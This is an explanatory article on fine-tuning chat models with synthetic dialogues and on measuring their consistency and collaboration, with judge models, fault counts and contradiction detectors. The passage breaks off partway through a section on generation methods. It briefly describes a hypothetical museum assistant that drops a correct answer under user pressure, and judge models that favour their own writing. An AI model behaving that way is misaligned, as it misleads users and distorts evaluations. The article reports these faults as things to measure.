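# Fine-tuning chat models on synthetic dialogues and its effect on consistency and collaboration

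## Chat models, fine-tuning and generated conversations

A chat model is a language model trained to answer a person message by message. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models, and many smaller ones are free to download, often with the word "Instruct" in their names. Anyone with a copy of the model and enough computing power can train it further on example conversations, which developers call fine-tuning. People used to write most of these examples, but other language models now write a large share of them. Some developers hope that training a model on long, orderly generated conversations will make it contradict itself less, keep to the subject and work with the user instead of merely answering the last message.

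### From base model to chat model

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, a model computes a probability for every token that might come next. Developers first train it to predict the next token in a very large collection of books, articles, code and forum threads. The result is called a base model, a term that *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) uses in the same way as most of the field.

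A base model only continues text. The *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter of the RLHF Book, an online textbook, illustrates this with the prompt "What is the capital of France?" A base model might continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy, as if the prompt were the start of a quiz. A chat model replies that the capital is Paris.

Prompting can make a base model behave somewhat like a chat assistant. If the prompt looks like a transcript between a user and a helpful assistant, and ends where the assistant should speak, the most likely continuation is a helpful reply. Marks and colleagues cite an early version of this method that placed fourteen sample conversations before the user's request. Fine-tuning trains the model to reply this way without sample conversations in the prompt.

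Before training, the developer chooses a chat template, a format that labels each message with a role. "System" marks standing instructions from whoever runs the service, "user" marks the person's messages and "assistant" marks the model's. A special token closes each message, and the model has to learn to produce it to end its replies. In an exercise in The RLHF Book, a small base model at first rambles and repeats the prompt, but after a few hundred training steps on human-written examples it gives short answers and stops.

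The best-known early case is InstructGPT, OpenAI's predecessor to ChatGPT, which showed that a modest amount of the right text can greatly change a model's behavior. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors to write and rank replies. The fine-tuning set had about 13,000 prompts. Once the model had also been trained using the rankings, the contractors preferred replies from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

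### What supervised fine-tuning trains

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the prediction task of pre-training and changes the text. The model now reads whole conversations, but only the assistant's tokens count towards its error. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go*, give the rule, which comes to this for a conversation made of tokens t₁, t₂ and so on:

L = − Σⱼ mⱼ · log p(tⱼ | t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁)

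Here p is the probability that the model assigns to token tⱼ given everything before it, and mⱼ is 1 if the token belongs to an assistant reply and 0 if it belongs to the user. L is the loss, which training reduces. With natural logarithms, a reply token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with probability 0.9 adds 0.11.

Take a conversation of three exchanges. A user says that she is vegetarian and asks for a dinner idea (x₁), and the assistant proposes lentil curry (y₁). She asks what to buy (x₂) and gets a shopping list (y₂). Then she asks for a starter (x₃), and the assistant suggests tomato soup (y₃). The loss for this conversation is:

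L = − log p(y₁ | x₁) − log p(y₂ | x₁, y₁, x₂) − log p(y₃ | x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, x₃)

None of the terms is the probability of x₁, x₂ or x₃, so the model isn't trained to predict what the user will type. Developers call this "masking" the user's turns. The model still uses the user's words as context, which is why they appear to the right of the bar. The word "vegetarian" occurs only in x₁, and a model that uses it will assign more probability to tomato soup and less to prawn cocktail in y₃.

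SFT could teach consistency only through the sample replies. Its formula rewards the model for reproducing them token by token and has no term for contradictions or topics. If the sample replies are consistent with earlier turns, a model that tracks those turns will predict the replies better. An example with a single exchange has no earlier turns to track. If the sample replies contradict themselves, the model will learn to do the same.

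A further problem is that plain SFT doesn't train the model to continue from its own replies. Wang and colleagues use teacher forcing, the normal practice, in which the model always continues from the replies in the dataset. In real use it has to continue from what it wrote earlier, including any mistakes.

Developers also differ over which assistant turns to train on. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes both common choices for two versions of one model. The version that answers directly trains on every assistant turn, while the version that writes out its reasoning before answering trains only on the last turn of each sample. To train on the earlier turns too, its developers cut a conversation into as many as five samples, each ending on a different reply.

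Two other kinds of training often follow. Preference tuning uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, with the better one marked. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the usual method, which raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a scoring model or an automatic check rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely.

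### Why developers generate the conversations

A dialogue counts as synthetic if a language model wrote one or both sides of it, so a log of a person talking to ChatGPT is half synthetic. The human half is scarce because it requires real users who stay for many messages and whose words a developer is allowed to use.

Public collections of chat conversations are large, but the conversations tend to be short. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compares several collections by the average number of exchanges per conversation, where an exchange is one user message and its reply. WildChat, whose makers offered free access to ChatGPT in return for consent to publish, averages 1.61. LMSYS-Chat-1M, which comes from a public demonstration site, averages 2.02. ShareGPT, a set of conversations that users chose to share, averages 3.51. The paper's own collection, taken from publicly shared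 links, averages 4.62, though its median is only 2.

Conversations seem to run longer in private use. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) asked 300 people to request their ChatGPT histories under European data-protection law and donate them. These conversations averaged 6.0 exchanges, against 1.7 in a newer release of WildChat. The gap is somewhat inflated because only people with at least 100 conversations could take part, but WildChat users who met the same conditions still averaged 2.6.

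The donated histories also show why such material rarely becomes training data. They are full of personal details, so the researchers do not share them with anyone and will delete them within three years of finishing the project. Money was a smaller obstacle, because the 138,000 conversations were cheap to collect, with each donor receiving at least $7. Personal details are hard to remove. WildChat's creators ran automatic anonymisation before publishing, but *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) reports that other researchers still found sensitive data in the published conversations. The problem is worse in medicine, because hospitals often cannot send a consultation to an outside service even for annotation. *Generating Schema-Aligned Synthetic Dialogues and Measuring Their Diversity* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by inventing both the patient record and the conversation.

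Paying people to write long conversations avoids the privacy problem but is again expensive. Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) observe in *TurnWise* that openly published training recipes consist mainly of single exchanges, and they tested whether chat models do worse in longer conversations. Ten models each answered the same request twice, once with no prior conversation and once at the end of a conversation on related topics, and GPT-4.1 judged which answer was better. For nine of the ten, including GPT-5.2, the answer at the end of the conversation won less than half the time. The shortage of long training conversations is a plausible cause, but this test alone cannot separate it from other causes.

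A developer can make a generated conversation as long as they like without using anyone's private information, but the user's messages are a guess at what a real person would write.

### The models involved

Up to four models take part in a typical experiment, and the order of work looks like this:

scenario → generator → synthetic dialogues → fine-tuning → student model ⇄ simulated user → transcript → judge → score

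The generator writes the training dialogues, starting from a scenario such as a traveller planning a trip. The researchers fine-tune a second model, the student, on that text. They can then test the student in conversation with a simulated user, a language model instructed to play the human side, which is much cheaper than using a volunteer. The judge, also a language model, scores the resulting transcript or picks the better of two replies. A model's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins. Some tests instead have the student continue conversations from an existing collection.

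*ConsistentChat* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2025) used Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, a large open model from Alibaba, to write sequences of user questions. A language model then wrote all the replies in a conversation at once. This produced about 15,000 conversations of about fifteen messages each. The paper fine-tuned three much smaller base models on these conversations, so the models were learning to chat at all as well as to chat consistently. Two models judged the results, including Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, which had also written the user questions.

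In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) kept the roles more separate. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played the user, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B was the student, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged how well the student engaged with the user. However, the simulated user also supplied the user's side of the conversations from which they built the training data, so the student was trained and tested with the same kind of partner.

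Most simulated users are ordinary chat models prompted to act as users. A model can also be trained for this role through SFT, with the loss computed on the user's turns instead of the assistant's. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) does this with real WildChat conversations. The training data also include an end-of-conversation signal, so the simulated user can leave, as real users do.

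### What can go wrong in a conversation

Suppose a museum uses a chat model as its booking clerk. A visitor asks about tickets for a group on Saturday. The model quotes €8 a head and correctly adds that the museum closes at six, but it doesn't ask how many people are coming, although groups of ten or more pay half price. She asks whether the café will be open and gets two paragraphs about the architect. When she says she thought the museum closed at five, the model apologises and agrees. It then calculates a total of €120 for her party of twelve, at €10 each instead of the €8 it quoted earlier. When she asks which entrance to use, it replies that as an AI language model it has no connection with any museum.

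Researchers use the word "inconsistent" for several of these faults. The change from €8 to €10 is self-contradiction, the paragraphs about the architect are topic drift, and the last reply drops the assigned role. Models can also lose their role unprompted. In early training runs, Mellum 2 introduced itself as an assistant made by Google, though its developers had used no Google models to generate data. They added a small set of self-introductions to correct this. In changing the closing time, the model abandoned a correct answer under pressure, which researchers often call sycophancy. The visitor had expressed doubt but given no evidence. If she had quoted a notice on the museum's door, changing the answer would have been sensible, so counting reversals alone would not measure this fault.

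Studies define consistency differently. In *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors*, Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues (2026) define it as agreement with earlier statements and with the speaker's assigned persona, along with factual correctness and the avoidance of needless repetition. They count going off topic as a failure of collaboration, whereas Chen and colleagues treat topic drift as close to central to inconsistency. The same change to a transcript could therefore improve its score on one measure of consistency and leave the other unchanged. The ten types of behaviour that Kamoi and colleagues count include persistent disagreement but have no separate category for giving in under pressure.

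"Uncollaborative" has two different senses. One is obstructive conduct, such as interrupting, refusing to accept a settled point, or dodging a question, as the model did with the café. Kamoi and colleagues have this sense in mind. They study simulated meetings and debates among people, where a realistic amount of obstruction is desirable, whereas in an assistant the same conduct is a defect.

The other sense is passive answering. The museum's model answered the question about tickets without asking how many people were coming, although the price depended on it. Wu and colleagues attribute this habit to training that rewards each reply by itself, which favours an immediate answer over a question whose benefit comes two messages later. In their example, a user wants help with an article, and the assistant can either write a conclusion immediately or first ask whether to keep the tone of the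 introduction. A model can fail in this way even if it is courteous, prompt and never obstructive. Asking more questions is not always better, however, because a model that Wu and colleagues merely instructed to be proactive sometimes asked for clarification it did not need.

Fine-tuning on generated conversations might fix only some of these faults, and a single score would not show which. A student model also picks up the generator's phrasing and layout along with any good conduct in the dialogues. A judge model related to the generator may favour that familiar style, an effect called preference leakage, so a higher score would not be enough to show that the training had reduced the faults.

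## How inconsistent and uncollaborative behaviour is measured

The museum's booking clerk in the earlier example changed its price from €8 to €10 a head and failed to answer a question about the café. To find out whether fine-tuning has improved such a clerk, a researcher has to score its conversations. The usual methods detect different faults, so the same clerk can score well on one and badly on another.

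### Six kinds of score

The simplest method is to show a judge model the whole transcript and ask for a score from 1 to 10. Kamoi and colleagues ask for one such score for consistency and one for collaborativeness. A single score doesn't show which turn lowered it, and it can combine several qualities. In *SOTOPIA*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) had models play characters with private goals, such as buying a chair for $80 from someone who wants $90, and scored each character on seven dimensions. One of these, believability, covers both how naturally the character behaves and how well its behaviour fits its profile. A model that talks naturally but forgets its profile could therefore get the same score as one that talks stiffly but follows it.

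Scoring each reply separately shows where a conversation went wrong. For *MT-Eval* (Kwan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 wrote a short reason and then gave most replies a mark from 1 to 10. However, a judge has to compare replies to find a contradiction between them. If a model quotes a price of €8 each and later says €10, the second reply can look correct unless the judge checks the first.

A judge can also count each kind of fault turn by turn. The clerk would get one fault for contradicting itself and another for not answering about the café. *Data Selection for Multi-turn Dialogue Instruction Tuning* (2026) uses labels such as topic drift, contradiction and repetition, and requires the judge to cite the turns concerned. Tracking turns also shows when a model starts to fail, which an average over the whole conversation would obscure. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026)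 gave models a single instruction to follow and found that they obeyed it less as the conversation grew, with drops of more than 11%.

Contradiction detectors check only whether a new statement conflicts with earlier ones, so they might flag the change of price but would not flag the café.

Another way to measure a model is to check whether it completed the task, regardless of how the conversation went. The clerk failed by this measure because it asked the visitor's party of twelve for €120 when they owed €48, at half of €8 each. If the task is to write code or work out a number, a program can check the result without a judge model. But a clerk that rambled, repeated itself and eventually reached €48 would pass. *ToolTurns* (2026) scored AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by operating other software, on both the quality of their dialogue and whether they completed the user's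 request. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.23, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation, so dialogue quality was a poor guide to whether users got what they had asked for.

Researchers check all the automatic methods against human ratings, but human raters also disagree with each other. In SOTOPIA, agreement between raters was 0.503 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between people and judge models tends to be higher when the question is narrow. In *NC-Bench* (2026), a person and a judge model gave the same pass or fail verdict on 95% of 60 replies. In *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), people and OpenAI's o4-mini applied specific written criteria to 1,712 cases, and their agreement was 0.873 after correcting for chance. However, someone has to write such criteria in advance, so they will miss faults that nobody expected.

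### Supplied history and the model's own history

Whichever score they use, researchers must either let the model hold the whole conversation, so that each reply builds on its earlier ones, or give it part of an existing conversation and ask only for the next reply. The second method takes little compute and gives every model the same context, but it leaves out any mistakes the model might have made in earlier turns.

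Suppose a test supplies a history in which the clerk has asked about the size of the group, heard that it is twelve, and quoted €4 per person. The model only has to multiply to get €48 and full marks, even though it might never have asked about the group's size if it had generated the earlier turns itself.

Some tests supply the earlier replies in a dialogue, as SFT does. A student can improve on these tests because they resemble its training, without getting better at continuing from replies it wrote itself.

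Dialogue systems had this problem before today's chat models. *Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?* (2020) compared booking systems on single turns and in whole conversations, and some that learned the entire task at once succeeded less often in whole conversations. One system misread a simulated user's price range, and the conversation got stuck with the user repeatedly asking for the postcode.

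Kwan and colleagues compared how models scored when they continued from their own replies and when those replies were replaced with checked answers from GPT-4. On tasks that depend on instructions from the first turn, Mistral's open model Mixtral scored 3.21 out of 10 with its own replies and 7.11 with the checked answers. GPT-4 rose only from 9.71 to 9.89, presumably because it had made few mistakes to begin with. On tasks where each turn asked a new question about the same document, the replacement made little difference to any model.

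Some of Mixtral's gain may have come from imitation, because correct earlier replies also serve as worked examples. *OmniAssistBench* (2026), which tests models on video and sound, ran the same comparison and found that the models quickly copied the format of the supplied answers and that their scores rose, though not always by much.

The share of failures that come from earlier mistakes depends on which failures one examines. Kwan and colleagues read 200 replies that scored much worse in conversation than when the model was given a single message, and attributed 48% to accumulated errors. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) puts the share at 70–90%, but it also counts earlier replies that looked correct but were misleading. Both analyses covered only cases that the model handled well when it got everything in one message, so neither figure applies to failures in general.

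A model's earlier replies can also help it. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 627 tasks, given either in one message or piece by piece over several turns. All five scored lower when the tasks came piece by piece, by between 0.137 and 0.224 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then replaced every earlier reply in the finished conversations with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its last answer again. The average score rose only slightly, from 0.550 to 0.577, but individual results changed a lot in both directions. Among tasks with a simple right or wrong result, 303 of 595 failures became successes and 195 of 1,329 successes became failures. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that required calling software functions and fell by 0.133 on coding tasks, perhaps because earlier drafts of the code were useful.

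Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the final score. That figure somewhat overstates the effect, because they tried about six replacements per conversation and a model's answer can change between runs. In a smaller check that compared replacements with unchanged reruns, the average gain was still 0.085. The user's messages stayed fixed, so the experiment doesn't show how a real user would have reacted to different replies.

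Models that reason before answering may be less affected by their own earlier errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models make more mistakes when their earlier mistakes are in view, and that hiding older turns helps if the task doesn't need them. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that the effect of earlier mistakes disappears when the model reasons first. Its tasks were looking up words and keeping a running sum, which are much simpler than advising a visitor.

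### Counting ten kinds of fault

CoCoEval, the framework Kamoi and colleagues built for their simulated meetings and debates, provides the fullest comparison of overall scores with fault counts. Its target for each fault is the rate at which humans commit it, not zero.

The test has 300 starting points, 50 from each of six collections of real transcripts. Two collections contain debates, and the others contain business, academic and government meetings. At each starting point, the model receives a description of the participants and their goals, a summary of the discussion so far and the 30 most recent turns. It then writes the next 30 turns for all the speakers, which are compared with what the people really said next. By the last turn, the model is continuing a conversation that includes 29 turns it wrote itself.

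OpenAI's o4-mini gave each continuation overall scores from 1 to 10 for consistency and collaborativeness, and counted the turns that showed each of ten behaviours. The first five behaviours in the table count as inconsistent and the other five as uncollaborative. The numbers are averages per 30 turns. GPT-4.1 wrote one turn at a time.

| Behaviour | What the speaker does | People | GPT-4.1, prompted | GPT-4.1, fine-tuned |
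|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical contradiction | Contradicts their own earlier statement or description | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Factual inaccuracy | States something false | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Misunderstanding | Misreads what someone else said | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Redundant information | Speaks at length and adds little | 0.38 | 1.46 | 2.44 |
| Repetition | Needlessly repeats something already said | 0.71 | 1.07 | 3.76 |
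| Persistent disagreement | Keeps rejecting a settled or well-supported point | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Interruption | Cuts another speaker off | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| Off topic | Leaves the subject | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Under-answering | Evades a question | 1.24 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Unclear intent | Leaves their meaning vague | 1.35 | 0.00 | 0.52 |

People scored 5.2 for consistency and 5.7 for collaborativeness. GPT-4.1, prompted to continue in a human-like way, scored 8.2 and 8.6. Under the rubric, a 10 requires all participants to agree and support one another's reasoning, which the two sides of a debate are not supposed to do, so the low human scores don't mean that the meetings were badly run.

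The model's scores also depended on how much it wrote at once. When GPT-4.1 wrote all 30 turns together, it scored 9.5 and 9.7 on the two scales, and most of the ten behaviours nearly vanished. In another condition, GPT-4.1 was given a list of the behaviours and told to produce them at the rate seen in the conversation so far. When it wrote one turn at a time, it overdid almost all of them and scored 1.3 on both scales. When it wrote 30 turns at once, it mostly failed to follow the instruction and scored 9.3 and 9.4. A study that reports only the model and the prompt would omit this setting, which can change the scores by eight points.

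Kamoi and colleagues ran a smaller test on conversations between people and chatbots, with GPT-4.1 simulating the user. In 25 long conversations, the real users persistently disagreed 0.92 times per continuation, compared with 0.20 for the simulated users. The real users also contradicted themselves 0.52 times per continuation, which the simulated users never did, but the simulated users repeated themselves more than twice as often. A chat model trained only on conversations with such simulated users gets few examples of people who change their story.

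### A matching score that hid a new fault

Kamoi and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 1,450 excerpts from the transcripts, which were human conversations rather than synthetic dialogues. The aim was realism, and success would have made the model less consistent and less collaborative.

The fine-tuned model and people received nearly the same overall scores, although their faults differed. Writing one turn at a time, the model scored 5.3 for consistency and 5.7 for collaborativeness, against 5.2 and 5.7 for people. It repeated itself 3.76 times per 30 turns, more than five times the human rate, and was redundant more than six times as often as people were. It showed most of the other eight behaviours less often than people did, with about 2.4 occurrences in total against about 4.5.

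In one simulated product meeting, five turns in a row expressed only agreement, such as "Exactly" and "Okay". Repetition was worst in academic meetings, where the model repeated itself nine times per 30 turns, compared with 0.57 times for people. The training set contained no academic meetings, which might explain the high rate. But even on the four collections it had trained on, the model averaged 3.0 repetitions, compared with 0.9 for people. The researchers applied a setting that penalises words the model has just used, which reduced the repetition but did not eliminate it.

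Part of the discrepancy comes from the rubric for the overall score. It treats consistency mainly as logical continuity, and under it the judge should not penalise length or phrasing in a coherent reply. It mentions redundancy only as a reason to give a 9 instead of a 10. Five speakers can therefore agree with each other in turn without breaking any of these rules. A different rubric might have caught the repetition, but only if its author had expected it.

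GPT-5.1 produced a similar case without fine-tuning. When its prompt listed the ten behaviours, it scored 4.6 and 4.5, not far below people's scores, yet its conversations were full of misunderstandings. In one, a professor explains that he isn't talking about changing a quantity, and a student immediately asks whether they would change it a bit.

An overall score can therefore stay the same, or match its target exactly, even when training introduces a new fault. Similarly, a student model fine-tuned on synthetic dialogues might contradict itself less but repeat itself more, and a single score could show only the improvement.

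### How well the judge agrees with people

Both the scores and the counts depend on o4-mini, so Kamoi and colleagues compared it with five doctoral students in language processing. The students scored 54 conversations without knowing which ones a model had written. The researchers calculated how similarly the raters ranked the conversations, using the same kind of correlation as ToolTurns. The correlation between o4-mini and the students was 0.546 for consistency and 0.586 for collaborativeness, compared with 0.521 and 0.441 among the students themselves. o4-mini thus agreed with the students only moderately, but about as well as they agreed with one another.

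To test the judge's counts, the students checked 1,080 turns from 36 conversations for faults. The judge did well on repetition, with a correlation of 0.613 and a total of 23 turns against the students' average of 18.4. On logical contradictions there was practically no correlation (0.044). The students found only 6.0 contradictory turns on average and agreed poorly on which conversations contained them, so the sample was too small to show whether the judge can recognise contradictions. The difference between 0.17 and 0.08 contradictions in the table above therefore means very little.

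The judge overcounted turns with unclear intent, flagging 42 where the students averaged 9.8. Its correlation with the students was 0.672, however, so it ranked the conversations in roughly the right order. Its counts can therefore still show that one system is vaguer than another, but the human figure of 1.35 vague turns per 30 is probably too high. The judge undercounted interruptions, finding 12 to the students' 33.4.

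The check also did not cover the conversations that matter most for the fine-tuning result. The students marked no turns from the fine-tuned model, and the overall scores they gave it were for conversations it had written 30 turns at a time, while the finding about repetition comes from conversations written one turn at a time. That finding is still fairly reliable, because the researchers noticed the repetition when they read the conversations themselves, and a fivefold difference is much larger than the judge's error on repetition in the sample.

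Replacing the judge changed the counts considerably. This table shows how many of the same 1,080 turns each judge flagged for six of the ten behaviours. "Instant" is a version of GPT-5.1 that reasons less before answering, and "High" is one that reasons more.

| Behaviour | Students' average | o4-mini | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5.1 High | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical contradiction | 6.0 | 4 | 15 | 12 | 6 |
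| Redundant information | 10.4 | 12 | 66 | 79 | 48 |
| Repetition | 18.4 | 23 | 91 | 72 | 72 |
| Persistent disagreement | 4.4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| Interruption | 33.4 | 12 | 6 | 0 | 22 |
| Unclear intent | 9.8 | 42 | 6 | 18 | 23 |

The other judges also agreed less with the students on the overall scores, with correlations between 0.177 and 0.437. Kamoi and colleagues think these models would need different prompts and some calibration against human ratings. They chose o4-mini because it matched the students best, so its agreement might be a little lower on new conversations. Fault counts from studies with different judges are not comparable, even if the studies use the same list of faults.

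Another way to test judges is to plant a flaw in a conversation, so the right answer is known without human raters. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RankJudge*, had GPT-5.5 write pairs of conversations about the same document, with a single flaw in one turn of one conversation. The judge had to name the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw, and got credit only if all three were correct. The seven types included self-contradiction, evasion and failing to ask for clarification. Of the 1,200 pairs, 652 remained after automatic checks, some human checks and the removal of pairs that were uninformative or likely to be mislabelled.

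Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 21 judges. GPT-5.5 came second, helped by a bias towards conversations it had written. The weaker judges tended to call every flaw evasion, and in the worst case a judge overestimated evasion's share of the flaws by 41.6 percentage points. Invented answers and needless refusals were the easiest flaws to catch. Failure to ask for clarification was among the hardest, as when the clerk quotes a price without asking about the size of the group. Nothing in such a reply looks wrong, so if the same difficulty arises in ordinary transcripts, judges will miss a good deal of passive answering.

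Tang and colleagues also asked the judges to score each conversation from 1 to 10 instead of choosing between two. The resulting ranking of judges was similar, with a correlation of 0.809, but a judge that is good at comparing conversations isn't necessarily as good at scoring them one by one.

### Detecting contradictions across turns

Contradictions are rare and easy to overlook, so researchers have built separate tools to detect them. *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) traces the approach to Dialogue NLI, a dataset from 2019. The dataset pairs sentences from a conversation or a speaker's description and labels each pair by whether one sentence supports the other, contradicts it or does neither. CDConv, a Chinese dataset from 2022, distinguishes contradictions within a sentence, contradictions of earlier turns and confusion of roles.

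Two sentences are often not enough to tell whether a speaker has contradicted themselves. *VISTA* (Lewis, Perrault and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a speaker who says in one turn that their brother lives out of town and in another that he lives in the city. In isolation, the statements could refer to two brothers, but the conversation makes clear that there is only one.

VISTA splits each reply into separate factual claims. A language model checks each claim against a reference document and a running list of claims from earlier turns. If it can't confirm a claim, it labels the claim as contradicted, lacking evidence, a matter of opinion or an admission of not knowing. VISTA does not normally give the model the whole conversation when it checks a claim. Lewis and colleagues tested VISTA on 500 dialogues, half of which contained a contradiction. They scored the results with F1, which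 runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a detector finds most contradictions and raises few false alarms.

With GPT-5 as the model, VISTA scored 24.9 without the full conversation and 86.1 with it. GPT-5 scored slightly higher, 89.1, when asked to judge the dialogue directly, without splitting anything into claims. For three of the other four models, splitting the replies and adding the conversation worked better than asking directly. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. When asked directly, it detected 94% of the contradictions, but only because it labelled most dialogues contradictory, and nearly half of those labels were wrong.

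Even the best of these results look more useful than they are because the test set is balanced. GPT-5, asked directly, found 87% of the contradictions and wrongly flagged about 8% of the consistent dialogues. Suppose that in real use one reply in a hundred contradicts an earlier one. Among 1,000 replies, a detector with the same error rates would catch about nine of the ten contradictions and raise about 79 false alarms, so roughly nine in ten of its warnings would be wrong. Lewis and colleagues found a similar rate of contradiction when they had annotators label 888 claims from other datasets. Only 8 were contradicted, even though the researchers had deliberately included conversations that seemed to contain contradictions. A raw count of flagged contradictions could therefore be mostly errors unless a person checks the flagged turns.

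Detectors also have to allow for legitimate changes. If the visitor says two more friends are coming, the clerk should change its total, and that isn't a contradiction. *SKG-Eval* (2026) stores the facts of a conversation as a network of statements and looks for conflicts using fixed rules and measures of similarity in meaning, without a judge model. When the user revises something, with words such as "change that to", the system identifies the old statement so that it doesn't count the revision as an inconsistency.

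*Towards Proactive Detection* deals with requests that conflict with something the user asked for earlier, without the user mentioning the conflict. For example, a visitor who wanted step-free access might later choose a tour that climbs the tower stairs. She may or may not have changed her mind, so the clerk should ask which she wants. If it books the tour without asking, a detector that compares only the clerk's own statements will find nothing wrong.

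## How the training dialogues are generated

Methods for generating synthetic dialogues differ mainly in how they produce the user's messages. A language model can write each message after reading the assistant's last reply, or write them all before the assistant's first reply. The choice affects how much the data costs, what faults it contains and how closely the user resembles a person.

### One message at a time

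In self-talk, a single model plays both the user and the assistant. The developer writes two sets of instructions, one for a user who wants something and one for a helpful assistant, and a program swaps them after every message. Graf and colleagues used self-talk as a baseline for their own method, TurnWiseData. To vary the conversations, they had the user react to replies by changing the original request, asking for clarification, or following up on something new in the reply.

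Self-talk needs only one model, but the two speakers share knowledge and habits. When the model writes a vague question as the user, it will probably interpret the question as intended when it answers, so the assistant seldom has to find out what the user meant.

The alternative is to have a simulated user talk to a separate assistant model. *LLM Roleplay* (Tamoyan, Schuff and Gurevych, 2024) describes a simple version. The simulated user receives a description of a person, including age group and education, and a goal, such as getting a four-verse poem about cats. It writes its first message in double quotation marks, and a program extracts the quoted text and sends it to the assistant. The program then shows the reply to the simulated user, which must either write another message or output "FINISH". This continues until the simulated user finishes or the conversation reaches a maximum length.

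The four models that Tamoyan and colleagues tested as users often broke these rules. Vicuna, an early open chat model, answered its own questions at a rate of 69%, compared with 5–6% for the others. GPT-4 had a 39% rate of writing several messages at once, so the program had to take the first. These rates are probably out of date, because newer models follow formats better. But the confusion of roles has a lasting cause. Developers train chat models to answer questions, and a simulated user has to ask them.

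Long conversations are harder to keep natural. In *DialogueForge*, Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) started each simulated conversation from a real opening exchange and let it run for up to 6 or 12 turns. A judge model decided whether each conversation could pass for a real chat, and the longer ones did worse. In one example, the judge flagged a user message because it read like a perfectly organised list of questions.

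Writing one message at a time also takes a lot of computation. A conversation of eight exchanges requires sixteen calls to a model, and each call processes everything written so far. CollabLLM needs even more computation because it simulates how the conversation might continue after each candidate reply.

### A whole dialogue in one call

Generating the entire conversation at once takes less computation. *PLACES* (Chen, Papangelis and colleagues, 2023) did this with OPT-30B, a base model from Meta. The lead author wrote ten short conversations by hand, which took about 45 minutes. Each prompt contained three of them, followed by a new topic and some background (for example, that Alice likes cats and Bob prefers dogs), and the model then wrote a new conversation. Human raters gave the results 4.63 for consistency, compared with 4.57 and 4.87 for two collections of conversations between people.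 People who talked to small chatbots fine-tuned on the three sets also rated them similarly, with a significant difference only in how interesting they were.

When a single call generates the whole dialogue, one model writes both speakers' lines. This makes it easier to keep the conversation orderly, but the model has both speakers' profiles before it writes the first line, so one speaker may know things the other has not yet said.

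The choice of characters also affects how often they contradict themselves. Jun and Lee (2025), in *Exploring Persona Sentiment Sensitivity in Personalized Dialogue Generation*, generated about 58,000 dialogues from pairs of profiles and automatically compared each speaker's lines with their profile. With Llama-3.1-8B, the contradiction rate was 14.7% when both profiles were negative ("I'm too short") and 9.8% when both were positive. The other three models showed the same pattern. The models seemed to leave out cheerful facts that didn't fit the conversation but include gloomy ones even when they didn't fit. A developer who wants few contradictions therefore has a reason to use cheerful characters, although this makes the simulated users less varied.

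### ConsistentChat: all the questions first

For ConsistentChat, Chen and colleagues used two separate model calls, one to write the user's turns and one to write the assistant's. They began with nine types of user intent: problem solving, education, health consultation, exploration, entertainment, simulation, emotional support, information retrieval and transactions. Each type has one or more planned flows that set the conversation's direction. A problem-solving conversation moves from diagnosing the problem to improving the solution, while an educational one might move from broad theory to specific situations. For each type, they generated about 100 scenarios, such as a home repair or a ticket booking.

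In the first call, Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct receives a topic and a flow and writes six to eight user questions, with no answers in between. The prompt instructs it to use everyday language and allows some questions to be vague. In the second call, a model receives the topic and the full list of questions and writes all the replies in one pass. The paper doesn't name this second model, but it was presumably Qwen again. Each scenario yielded more than 15 conversations, for a total of about 15,000.

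The second call must include the later questions because the first call generated them without any replies. Suppose the third question in a museum conversation is "How long does the second tour take?" The second reply then has to mention at least two tours. If the model were given only one question at a time, it might mention a single tour, and the visitor's next question would make no sense. Given the whole list, the model can prepare for that question and avoid advice that a later question would force it to withdraw.

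A deployed model has no such view. Let xₜ be the user's message number t, yₜ the reply to it and n the number of questions. The generator draws each reply from

p(yₜ | x₁, …, xₙ, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

while a deployed model has to use

p(yₜ | x₁, …, xₜ, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

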